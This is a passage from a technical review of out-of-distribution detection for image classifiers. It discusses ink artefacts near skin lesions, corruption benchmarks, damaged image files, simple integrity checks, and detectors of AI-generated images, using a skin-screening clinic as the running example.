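This correction raised the AUROC from 9% to over 99% on the digits, and from 9.5% to 93% for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. It is a ratio of the kind Zhang and Wischik describe, with noisy versions of the training images as the alternative. Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in bacterial DNA, where the share of the bases G and C strongly affected the density. The correction helped less there, raising the AUROC from 63% to 76%.

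*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that the method has two settings to tune and requires both models to represent the background equally well. Ren and colleagues tuned the settings on other OOD images, so the correction relied on some assumptions about which OOD images might appear. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) describes two rival explanations for the original failure. One is that a model's most probable images are unlike the ones it typically generates, and the other is that the fitted model is wrong. The correction's success is good evidence that backgrounds matter for clothes and digits, but it doesn't rule out the other causes in other datasets.

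### Ink beside a lesion

The most relevant case for the skin clinic is a mole with ink beside it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how the colour of such a foreign object, or artefact, affects detection. They tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks made from skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of industrial parts, and labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact.

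They trained their skin classifiers on 25,266 images without ink, rulers or colour charts, then treated images with ink or a colour chart as OOD. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. Red is close to the average colour of the lesions, so the ink that looked more like the lesions was easier to detect, although one would normally expect similarity to the training images to make detection harder.

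The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

The table gives the AUROC of three detectors. "Similar" charts are red, orange or yellow, and "dissimilar" ones are green, blue, black or grey.

| Detector | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
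|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| MSP | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |

The Mahalanobis score does seven points better than MSP on red ink and five points worse on the other colours. Averaged over the ink and chart benchmarks, detectors that use internal features lost 7.1 points when the colour was dissimilar, while detectors based on the classifier's confidence lost 1.5. Only one of the 40 detectors, which measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs an image, had no loss on any of the three skin benchmarks.

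Only 22 images contained red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. Anthony and colleagues report a highly significant difference between red and green ink across 25 trained models, but they tested every model on the same 22 red images and 22 green ones. Their result shows that the difference persists when the model is retrained, but not that it would hold for a new set of red-ink photographs.

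They also chose each detector's best settings separately for each type of artefact, which a clinic could not do without knowing which artefacts to expect. With some choices of network layer, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than purple or black ink.

### Controls for colour

Images with red charts might differ from images with black charts in other ways, such as the clinic that took them. To test this, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts without changing their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion.

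When the red charts were turned black, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC for them fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. For the charts that became lesion-coloured, it rose from 95.4% to 96.1%. If something else about the images had made the red charts easier to detect, they should have stayed easier after the colour change. Colour therefore affects detection, although the effect on charts is small. The gap was much larger for ink, but there was no such control for it.

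A second control kept the artefacts the same and changed the object the model had to recognise. Anthony and colleagues trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright in X-rays, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The average AUROC for detecting dark squares was 6.3% lower than for bright ones. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new models. With these models, bright squares were harder to detect, by 4.3%. Because the squares were the same in both tests, this is the best evidence that the effect depends on which features the model has learned to use.

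The metal-nut benchmark provides less evidence because it has only 16 ink images and the two ink colours are almost equally far from the colour of the nuts. Anthony and colleagues also identify the ink colour more similar to the nuts as blue in one place and black in another.

### Feature variance and two remedies

Anthony and colleagues think colour differences mostly move an image's features in directions that already vary a lot among the training images. The Mahalanobis score gives these directions little weight, so even a large difference in colour may add little to an image's distance.

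To test this, they split the features into separate directions and measured how well each one distinguished similar from dissimilar artefacts. Directions that distinguished them better tended to have higher variance (rank correlation 0.47).

They then removed the five directions that the charts had shown to be most sensitive to colour, and tested the result on ink. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose from 63.6% to 75.8% on dissimilar ink and from 77.0% to 77.5% on red, closing most of the gap. But removing ten directions instead of five cut the AUROC to 59% on dissimilar ink and 54% on red. Removing the directions also lowered the performance of XOOD-M, another feature-based detector, on both kinds of ink.

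The success of this remedy also suggests that the explanation is incomplete. If the only problem were that the colour directions counted for too little, removing them should not have helped. Perhaps the inked images were unusually close to the average in those directions, which would have made them look more familiar.

The other remedy was to vary the colours of the training images at random. A small amount of variation raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 85.6% on red ink and 70.9% on the other colours, but the gap remained. A large amount narrowed the gap slightly but lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points. Results for other detectors were mixed, and MSP became worse at detecting red ink.

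### Should a detector flag a familiar class?

Ink next to a mole doesn't change whether the mole is malignant. Ming and colleagues would therefore want the classifier to label the image as usual. They argue that when the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes, the goal is to classify the image accurately, which should not be confused with OOD detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats its restyled and corrupted images in much the same way.

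Anthony and colleagues reply that some changes hide or distort the evidence needed for a diagnosis without changing the label. They would flag such an image even if the model answered correctly, since a lucky answer gives no reason to trust the model. They add that hospitals often can't collect training images with every possible artefact, because the images are hard to obtain and raise privacy concerns. In their tests, accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink.

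These losses justify some protection for the current model, but flagging images also discards correct answers. Suppose a classifier is right about 85% of clean images and 65% of images with purple ink. Flagging 100 inked images would stop 35 wrong answers and discard 65 correct ones. That may be worthwhile if a dermatologist can look at the flagged images, but not if nobody can.

Generalisation makes the most sense when the ink lies beside the lesion, because the whole lesion is still visible. The Waterbirds results suggest that training on suitable examples could make the classifier much less dependent on what surrounds the lesion. Until then, the clinic could train an ordinary classifier to recognise ink, since ink is a known problem, and keep the OOD detector for objects that nobody anticipated. But if the ink covers the lesion's border, training cannot recover what is underneath, and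 the system should request another photograph.

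## Corrupted images and damaged files

A blurred photograph of a mole still shows the mole, but a classifier can label a completely black image correctly only by luck. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction between noise and anomalies. Noise results from a small sensor failure or interference that degrades an image. An anomaly results from a severe failure that destroys the content, leaving, for example, a black image or one with many pixels out of place.

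Two of the three detection tasks handle black frames badly. New-class detection should accept the frame, because the lesion's true label is on the list. Failure detection accepts any answer that happens to be correct, as it would with the half-decoded grey file. At the screening clinic, where 90% of lesions are benign, a classifier that labels every black frame "benign" is right about 90% of the time. A perfectly calibrated classifier would give that label a probability of 0.90, because the frame contains no evidence to shift the base rate, and an MSP of 0.90 would pass most thresholds. The clinic should still refuse these answers, since every patient would get the same one. Its reference distribution therefore has to specify a minimum image quality as well as a list of labels.

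### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Most research on degraded images uses ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by altering ImageNet's validation photographs with software. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete particles; and impulse noise, which scatters stray coloured pixels and can come from bit errors.
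- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, a camera that moves quickly, and a camera that moves rapidly towards the object.
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 types of corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. To compare networks, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities of a corruption, then divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. A ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightness changes and 89% as many on frosted-glass blur. The average over all types was 77%. On the original photographs it made 55% as many, so corruption reduced its advantage over AlexNet.

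They combine the severities because the same corruption can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength. Anyone designing a system that has to accept or refuse each image needs to know the strength at which a corruption becomes destructive.

### One photograph from mild to severe noise

Suppose a dermatologist distinguishes malignant from benign moles by thin pigment lines. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a mole is 60 levels darker than the skin around it, and its lines are 20 levels darker than the rest of the mole. The camera adds random noise to each pixel independently, so averaging n pixels divides the noise by √n. The mole covers enough pixels to average 100 of them, but each short piece of line covers only four. The table shows each feature's contrast divided by the noise left after averaging.

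| Noise (standard deviation) | Lines | Whole mole | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 60 | Classify |
| 20 | 2.0 | 30 | Depends on measured accuracy |
| 40 | 1.0 | 15 | Reject |
| 80 | 0.5 | 7.5 | Reject |
| 160 | 0.25 | 3.8 | Reject |

At a noise level of 40, the lines are no stronger than the noise, so most of the evidence for a diagnosis is gone, though the mole is still obvious. An app that only counts moles could accept all five versions of the photograph, but the clinic should refuse the last three and ask for another picture.

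Whether the system should accept an image at a noise level of 20 depends on how often the classifier is correct on such images and how harmful a mistake is. Suppose a wrong answer is as bad as w referrals to a dermatologist who can still read the image. If the classifier's accuracy on these images is a, accepting one does an average harm of (1 − a)w, compared with 1 for referring it, so the system should refer the image if a is below 1 − 1/w. This limit is 75% for w = 4 and 90% for w = 10. In the brightness experiment of Guérin and colleagues, a system with w = 4 would accept images up to a brightness factor of 2, where accuracy was still 80%, and one with w = 10 would accept only the originals.

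The severity at which accuracy starts to drop also varies with the type of corruption. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, and shot noise did so from severity 4. The benchmark leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a network recognised a Persian cat despite JPEG compression or low contrast, but classified it as a chow-chow under Gaussian noise.

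Better training can make a model accurate on more severely corrupted images, provided they still contain the information needed to classify them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer OOD for models trained on web images, which already include plenty of blur and compression. They designed six new distortions and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers on them. Accepting only images that a person can still identify may therefore be too strict for such models.

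### Blur and noise in untrained networks

An untrained network has no reference distribution, so an OOD score computed from it should be no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, tested this with seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. They compared ordinary ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the drawings and paintings in ImageNet-R, and the most severe blur and noise in ImageNet-C.

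The AUROC was about 50% for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, as expected. It was above 50% for blurred images, so the detectors tended to flag them. It was below 50% for images with heavy noise, so the detectors tended to rate these as more familiar than clean photographs. They tended to do the same with ImageNet-R.

One likely reason is that even random filters respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose two neighbours have brightnesses of 120 and 100. Blur might change them to 112 and 108, reducing the difference from 20 to 4, while noise might change them to 150 and 80, increasing it to 70. Larger differences produce larger numbers throughout the network and therefore larger logits. If a clean image gives logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, its MSP is 0.37. Multiplying these logits by five raises the MSP to 0.51, although the network has learned nothing about any class. This could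 explain the results for scores that increase with the size of the logits. Distance-based scores would need another explanation, because larger features usually lie further from the stored ones.

A detector's success on blurred images is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what normal images look like, because its response may come partly from the sharpness of the image and the structure of the network. This response can also go in the wrong direction, since the untrained networks treated heavily noisy images as familiar.

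The test is less conclusive for detectors like the Mahalanobis score, which store features of the training images and so have a kind of reference even when the weights are random. A score that responds without training can also still be useful. A simple sharpness meter would fail this test, but it could help a clinic find out-of-focus photographs.

Training doesn't prevent detectors from confusing corruption with novelty. Yang and colleagues also used 13 trained networks to compare corrupted photographs of familiar objects with clean photographs of new ones. When all the corrupted photographs counted as in-distribution, MSP had an AUROC of 55.5% and nearest-neighbour distance 39.7%, in line with the poor full-spectrum results in *OpenOOD v1.5*. When only those the network labelled correctly counted as in-distribution, the figures rose to 80.8% and 51.9%. MSP is therefore fairly good for predicting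 whether the network's answer is right, but poor for detecting whether a strange-looking image shows a new class.

### Training a network to be unsure

Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a set of sample outliers, can reduce accuracy on degraded images. The network minimises

L = (average loss on labelled images) + α × (average loss on outliers).

The loss on an outlier is the cross-entropy between an even distribution and the network's prediction. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a loss of −(0.1 × ln 0.91 + 0.9 × ln 0.01), or about 4.15. An even prediction of 0.1 for every class has the lowest possible loss, ln 10, or about 2.30.

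Li and colleagues, whose earlier example was a network that labelled dogs as trucks, trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other with outlier exposure, using α = 0.5 and an outlier set called TIN-597. Each training step used 128 labelled images and 256 outliers. They then measured accuracy on three sets of images that show CIFAR-10's classes but look different:

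- CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10;
- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes;
- the nine classes that STL-10 shares with CIFAR-10.

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy under these shifts by over 10%, averaged over three training runs. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

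Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to training the network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of images. Lower confidence alone would not reduce accuracy, which depends only on which class the network ranks first. But training the network to give every class equal probability on the outliers removes the differences between classes, so if a corrupted photograph of a ship has features like those of the outliers, the network may no longer rank "ship" first. The experiment used one small network and one outlier set, so the size of the drop could be quite different with others.

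This tradeoff may suit a system that rejects all degraded images anyway, although it would still lose some accuracy on clean ones. For a system that should classify mildly blurred photographs, outlier exposure improves detection but makes classification worse.

### A benchmark of safety monitors

Ferreira and colleagues tested three detectors, which safety engineers call monitors, on 79 test sets based on small photographs and traffic signs. One monitor reconstructs the image and flags it if the result is poor. Another flags an image if the network's internal activations fall outside the range recorded in training. The third is ODIN, the refinement of MSP that Baek and colleagues also tested. The test sets covered new classes, deliberate attacks, noise, severe anomalies, and shifts such as fog.

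Ferreira and colleagues scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Overall, they found the monitors no more accurate than guessing, with no statistically significant difference between the three. They give no separate scores for noise and severe anomalies, so the benchmark doesn't show whether monitors catch black images more reliably than grainy ones.

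Results for individual weather conditions vary widely. On traffic signs, the reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog. On the small photographs, the activation monitor flagged every image in the snow test, including the clean ones.

The monitors also lowered the traffic-sign classifier's score on familiar images from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64, because they overruled many correct answers. The classifier was very small even for 2021, and newer detectors may do better. A safety engineer would still want a simpler defence against completely black images.

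### Checks that need no trained detector

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, listed the ways a car's front camera can fail and sorted them by whether the camera delivers an altered image or none at all. Missing images are easy to detect because a timer can raise an alarm when a frame is late. Most of the listed faults alter the image. Dead pixels leave dots, a cracked lens adds lines, and a broken shutter can make the frame entirely black or white.

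Three kinds of check can catch some of these faults without a trained detector.

The first is a checksum, a short number that a program computes from all the bytes in a file. A simple one adds up the bytes and keeps the remainder after division by 256. Bytes of 200, 100 and 50 add up to 350, which leaves 94. If the 100 changes to 101 during transfer, the receiver computes 95 instead of 94, which shows that the file is damaged. Swapping two bytes would leave this sum unchanged, so real systems use longer checksums that also depend on the order. The PNG format has checksums built in, but JPEG doesn't, so a clinic that stores JPEG files has to keep the checksums separately.

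The second check is whether the decoder, the program that turns a file into pixels, reports an error. Some decoders return the part of the file they could read and fill the rest with grey, as in the skin clinic's half-decoded file, so the clinic should treat decoder warnings as errors.

The third check compares the picture with simple limits on its width, height, average brightness and share of identical pixels.

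| Fault | Checksum made when the camera saved the file | Decoder | Size and value limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes change in storage or transfer | Caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
| The end of the file is missing | Caught | Usually caught | Caught if a large area is uniform |
| The shutter stays closed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The sensor puts rows in the wrong place | Missed | Missed | Missed |
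| The lens is out of focus | Missed | Missed | Usually missed |

A matching checksum only shows that the file hasn't changed since the camera saved it, so a black frame can pass. Shifted rows also pass limits on pixel values, because moving pixels doesn't change their average, their range or how many have each value. Comparing each row with the next could reveal the shift, since neighbouring rows in a real photograph usually look alike.

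The remedy for a corrupted image depends on the cause. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, say that engineers can deal with sensor faults by adjusting the sensor or using a backup. A second camera helps if the first has a cracked lens, but in fog both would produce much the same image.

### Damaged files that still open

Storage devices correct small errors automatically. *Bitstream-Corrupted JPEG Images are Restorable* (2023) explains that worn memory cells can produce more errors than the device can correct, and that a standard JPEG decoder may then stop partway through the picture.

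A small error can ruin much of a JPEG because the format uses codes of different lengths. If 0 stands for A, 10 for B and 11 for C, the bits 01011 mean A, B, C. Flipping the second bit gives 00011, which means A, A, A, C. That makes four symbols instead of three, so everything that follows is out of place. JPEG also stores the average brightness of each block as a difference from the block before, so one error can make the rest of the picture too light or too dark.

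Adding noise to the pixels, as ImageNet-C does, therefore doesn't imitate this kind of damage. *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling* (2026) makes the same objection and introduces a simulator that damages the file itself. The simulator divides the file into segments, picks some at random, and flips a bit in some of their bytes or deletes those bytes.

In *ByteAction*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this simulator on photographs of people performing 40 kinds of action. The mildest setting damaged about 12% of the bytes, and only about 0.7% of the files could still be decoded. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 85.3% to 0.02%, with undecodable files counted as errors.

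Nearly all of that drop in accuracy occurred because the decoder could not open the files, but the ResNet-50 also did poorly on the few that opened. Its accuracy of 0.02% over all files means it classified only about 3% of the readable ones correctly, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. The fact that a file opens is therefore poor evidence that its image is intact.

In *Image Bitstream Fine-grained Understanding for Privacy-Friendly AIoT*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with milder damage and models that describe pictures in words. They replaced 2%, 5% or 10% of the bytes in photographs of dogs, and on average 34% of the files still opened. GLM-4.6V-Flash named the right breed for 82% of the intact photographs, but its accuracy on the damaged files that opened works out at about 4%.

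One example used a photograph of a husky lying by a fireplace, with 2% of the file's bytes replaced. Qwen-VL-Chat described a German shepherd standing in a green field, and GPT-5.1 described a small dog on a concrete floor. Neither mentioned any damage. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly described a husky and said that digital artifacts covered parts of the picture. The example shows that a fluent description doesn't prove the file is intact, but these are older models, and one photograph isn't enough to estimate how often each would notice a fault.

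Both groups also trained models that read the bytes without decoding them. The model of Li, Yu and colleagues correctly classified 62.0% of intact files, 59.3% of those with mild damage and 27% of those with about 56% of their bytes damaged. The damaged files therefore contained much usable information that the decoder could not recover. However, on intact files this model was far less accurate than the ResNet-50. The model of Yu and colleagues handled replaced or deleted bytes well, but repeating bytes cut its accuracy on breeds from 58% to 21%.

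*On the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Image Compression to Bit-Flip Errors* (2026) reports that flipping one bit in 10,000 made several newer image formats that use neural networks produce pictures that didn't resemble the original. In one of these formats, a single number in the file selects a whole set of building blocks for the picture, so one wrong bit can replace the entire set. If the resulting picture looks like an ordinary photograph, the damaged file could decode without an error and pass every limit on size and brightness, but a checksum on the file would still catch the damage.

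If an image file fails its checksum, the skin clinic can request the file again. The patient doesn't need to return for another photograph if the original is intact. A model that reads damaged bytes would be useful mainly when no good copy exists, and even then a dermatologist would have no picture to check its answer against.

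## Synthetic images of familiar things

A generated image of a mole can pass the checks that catch damaged files, because it decodes without an error and has an ordinary size and brightness. It also looks like a mole, so one of the skin classifier's labels fits it. Only its origin is unusual, since it is not a photograph of a real patient's mole.

Whether a system should accept a synthetic image of a familiar thing depends on whether its reference distribution specifies where images come from. An app that names dog breeds should classify a generated image of a poodle as a poodle, since the breed is on its list. A register of lost dogs is meant to contain photographs of real dogs, so the same image is out-of-distribution there, however realistic it looks.

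MSP is unlikely to depend much on whether an image is real or generated. A generator learns to produce the features that make a picture look like a mole, and those features also raise the classifier's logit for "mole". If the generated mole gets logits of 1, 4 and 0, like the clear photograph in the earlier example, its MSP is also 0.94, and no threshold can separate the two. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) reports AUROCs of only 56% and 65% for MSP with two classifiers on generated pictures of ImageNet classes.

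### How detectors look for a generator's traces

Most detectors of generated images are classifiers with two labels, real and generated. They need evidence that doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

Some detectors look for traces of enlargement, because many generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps. The simplest way to enlarge a row is to copy each value, which turns 100, 120, 90 into 100, 100, 120, 120, 90, 90. The differences between neighbours are then 0, 20, 0, −30 and 0, so every other difference is zero. Actual generators blend the values and add detail, but they can leave a fainter pattern of the same kind. NPR, a detector from 2024, examines these relations between neighbouring pixels. Other detectors look for the peak that a repeating pattern produces in the image's frequency spectrum, which measures how strongly brightness varies at each spacing.

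Reconstruction error can also help identify synthetic images. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) explains that generative models can reconstruct synthetic images more faithfully than photographs. The detector AEROBLADE therefore passes each image through a generator's autoencoder, which compresses the image into a short code and expands it again. It then measures how much the result differs from the original. If a generated mole changes by 2 brightness levels on average and a photographed one by 6, a threshold of 4 separates them. But an image from a generator with a different autoencoder might also change by 6 and be mistaken for a photograph.

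A detector can also use features from a large pretrained model, as UnivFD does by training a simple classifier on CLIP's features. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) finds that CLIP groups real images together but does not by itself distinguish them from generated ones. This makes sense because the captions in CLIP's training data usually describe a picture's subject, not how it was made.

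In AI-generated image detection, "out-of-distribution" usually describes an image from a generator missing from the detector's training set. Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*. They process the fine noise in each image to remove the fingerprints of particular generators, which improved detection of images from unseen generators by 12.6% on average. Relative to the training set, an image from a familiar generator is in-distribution, although the detector should still flag it as synthetic.

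### Tests that measure the file format

A detector can do well on a test without learning anything about generators if the real and generated images also differ in some other way. In GenImage, a widely used benchmark, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are PNG files. JPEG compression leaves traces in the pixels, so a detector can score well by treating every image with those traces as real. It would then label any generated image saved as a JPEG as real. A detector can also rely on image dimensions, since the photographs vary in size and shape while generators often produce squares of a fixed size.

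Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues showed in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) that detectors trained on GenImage learn from differences in compression and size. Removing both differences raised the performance of two standard networks on images from other generators by more than 11 percentage points. The networks had apparently been relying on these differences instead of learning more general signs that an image was generated.

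The same flaw can make a detector look robust. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve one reconstruction-based detector. The photographs were already JPEG-compressed, so compressing every image again initially degraded the photographs less than the generated images. Correcting the formats changed this trend but not the ranking of the detectors.

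The real and generated images should also match in subject matter. If the real images are holiday snapshots and the generated ones are fantasy portraits, a detector can succeed by recognising portraits. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) addresses this by testing on images generated from descriptions of the real photographs. For GenImage, it also compresses the generated images to about the same quality as the photographs.

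Researchers can check a test set of real and generated images by training a simple classifier only on each file's format, dimensions and compression quality. If this classifier can separate the real images from the generated ones, a detector's high score on the same files is weak evidence that it recognises generated images.

### Detectors trained on photographs alone

Any collection of generated images will go out of date as new generators appear. One response is to model only photographs and flag any image that doesn't fit the model, which makes photographs the reference distribution.

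Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, built such a detector, called SDAIE. It works as follows:

1. A network learns to predict Exif tags from the pixels of 930,000 photographs. For example, it identifies the camera model and decides which of two photographs has the longer focal length.
2. To stop the network from relying on the subject, the method cuts each photograph into small patches, discards their positions and filters out everything but fine detail.
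3. The method fits a mixture of five normal distributions to the network's features for 10,000 photographs.
4. It flags any image whose density under this mixture is below the second percentile for those photographs.

This is a low-density score, but it uses features chosen to reflect how a camera forms an image. Its accuracy depends heavily on that choice. SDAIE averaged 81.0% across 17 generators, while the same kind of mixture fitted to CLIP's features averaged 53.3%.

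SDAIE's accuracy varied widely between generators. It averaged 89.3% on nine diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, and 71.7% on eight GANs, an older type trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. On one of the GANs, GauGAN, it was only 55.3%.

A poor threshold explains some of the errors. On face images from StarGAN, accuracy was 74.5%, but the average precision, which depends only on how the images rank, was 99.1%. The scores therefore ranked the images almost perfectly, but the threshold came from photographs in ImageNet and LSUN, not from the celebrity portraits in that test. In 13 of the 17 tests, the photographs came from ImageNet or LSUN, so the average across tests may be too optimistic for a clinic with its own cameras. However, accuracy was still 89.4% on images from the diffusion model SDXL, where the photographs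 came from another collection.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a two-class version, using images from one GAN as the generated class. This raised average accuracy to 94.3%, but saving the test images as JPEGs at quality 95 reduced it to 78.5%, and halving their width and height reduced it to 79.5%. The two-class version also labelled 98.7% of 1,000 cartoons as not AI-generated. Those labels are correct, but cartoons don't come from a camera either, so a system meant to accept only photographs should reject them.

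### Near-copies of real photographs

In *Beyond Artifacts*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) also start from photographs but create their own counterexamples. Their method, REM, encodes each photograph with an autoencoder, adds a little random noise to the code and decodes it into an image that looks almost the same. A network then learns to separate the originals from these near-copies and to give consistent results when an image has been compressed or otherwise degraded. REM needs no images from text-to-image generators, but its near-copies contain traces of the autoencoder, so it isn't trained on real images in quite the same sense as SDAIE.

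Liu and colleagues tested REM on RealChain, a new dataset of 7,000 photographs from four public collections and 7,000 images from six recent generators, including Flux.1, Qwen-Image and Nano Banana. They tested clean images and images that had gone through a random series of uploads, downloads, filters, stickers, crops and screenshots. The table gives the share of photographs each detector accepted as real and the share of generated images it caught.

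| Detector | Photographs accepted, clean | Generated images caught, clean | Photographs accepted, after sharing | Generated images caught, after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 94.7% | 87.9% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| DDA | 89.5% | 88.2% | 79.3% | 52.4% |
| NPR | 53.1% | 95.5% | 73.5% | 37.9% |
| UnivFD | 96.8% | 11.6% | 95.8% | 6.9% |
| SAFE | 98.2% | 24.5% | 99.3% | 0.3% |

REM's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on real and synthetic images, fell from 91.3% to 84.2%. SAFE raises few false alarms after sharing, but only because it accepts nearly every image as real. DDA, the strongest competing detector, is trained on real and reconstructed images that match in content and format, but it still missed nearly half of the shared synthetic images. REM wrongly flagged about 15% of the shared photographs, which would be far too many for a news agency that receives thousands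 a day. REM was also trained on photographs from one of the four collections that supplied the test photographs, which may have improved its results.

The results for NPR suggest that file format can greatly affect a detector's accuracy. Zhong and colleagues trained a version of NPR that averaged 92.1% accuracy on their 17 generators, but this fell to 50.1% when they compressed every image slightly. Liu and colleagues tested NPR on the same 17 generators after matching the JPEG quality of the real and generated images, and it averaged 53.1%. The two groups used differently trained versions, so format may not explain the whole gap. But both low scores are close to chance, so it is doubtful that the 92.1% reflected a general ability to recognise generated images.

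Some newer detectors tolerate compression much better. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on 20 sets of generated images. When JPEG quality dropped from 100 to 30, GAPL's balanced accuracy fell from 91.3% to 74.7%, while CuRe, the paper's own method, fell only from 92.8% to 90.4%. Halving the image dimensions barely affected either detector.

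### A contest with newer generators

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge that controlled for many of these differences. The organisers generated images from descriptions of real photographs and matched the two groups in resolution, shape and JPEG quality. They used 20 open-source generators for the training set and reserved the commercial generators and most of the best open-source ones for validation and testing. They also distorted half of the test images with one to five operations, such as blur, compression or an attack designed to erase watermarks.

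The winning team had an AUROC of 99.7% on clean images and 97.2% on distorted ones. Another team had 99.5% on clean images but only 83.4% on distorted ones, so a high AUROC on clean images is weak evidence of robustness.

These scores overstate how well the winners would handle a completely new generator. Teams could add their own training data, and the winners used images from commercial systems, including Seedream and Nano Banana Pro. Related models were among the challenge's newest generators. The runners-up, who scored almost the same, added images from Qwen-Image, one of the reserved models. The contest shows that large detectors whose developers keep collecting new examples can recognise images from current generators, but not how long a detector stays accurate without updates.

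von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, tested what happens without such updates. They ran 12 existing detectors, without retraining them, on 10,000 images from the NTIRE dataset. The best had an AUROC of 62.4%, and five did worse than guessing. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real images, none caught more than 13.5% of the generated ones.

They then ran the detectors on 9,115 smartphone photographs from the web. They set each detector's threshold where its false-alarm and miss rates were equal, first on older GAN images and then on the NTIRE images. UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs (about 18) with the first threshold and 39.1% (about 3,560) with the second. Only the threshold changed, so a false-alarm rate means little without knowing which images were used to set the threshold. At the first threshold, UnivFD also caught almost none of the modern generated images,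 so its low false-alarm rate was of little use.

### When the camera itself uses AI

Liu and colleagues argue that photographs make a stable reference because physics and camera design limit how they can look. Keuper and Keuper (2025) dispute this in *Deepfakes*. Over 90% of photographs now come from smartphones, which often combine several exposures and process them with neural networks. Yet most benchmarks take their real images from collections ten to fifteen years old.

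Keuper and Keuper tested a frequency-based detector on a few dozen RAW (unprocessed-format) pictures from recent iPhones. It accepted all the iPhone 13 mini pictures taken in good light, half of those taken in poor light and none of the iPhone 15 Pro pictures. The test included too few pictures to establish how often this pattern occurs or whether the phones' processing caused it.

Von Stryk and Keuper looked for the same effect in their larger set. If AI processing causes false alarms, photographs from phones that use more of it should trigger more false alarms. This happened for only two of the 12 detectors. Four had significantly fewer false alarms on such photographs, and the other six showed no clear difference. However, among photographs in the full collection whose phone release date is known, only 0.03% came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the question remains open for current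 phones.

It is also unclear which images count as synthetic. Von Stryk and Keuper count an image as real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever processing the phone applied, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) explains that some phones now use generative models for digital zoom and night photography, and that these models can invent details. Suppose a phone's model turns an unreadable digit on a distant number plate into a clear 8. The photograph is then partly captured and partly generated. It may be fine for an album, but a court should not rely on it to identify the car.

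### Partly edited photographs

An edited photograph can come partly from a camera and partly from a generator, as when someone photographs an arm and uses a generator to add a mole. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a review, excludes such pictures and covers only fully generated images. This makes the task clearer but leaves out an obvious way to commit fraud.

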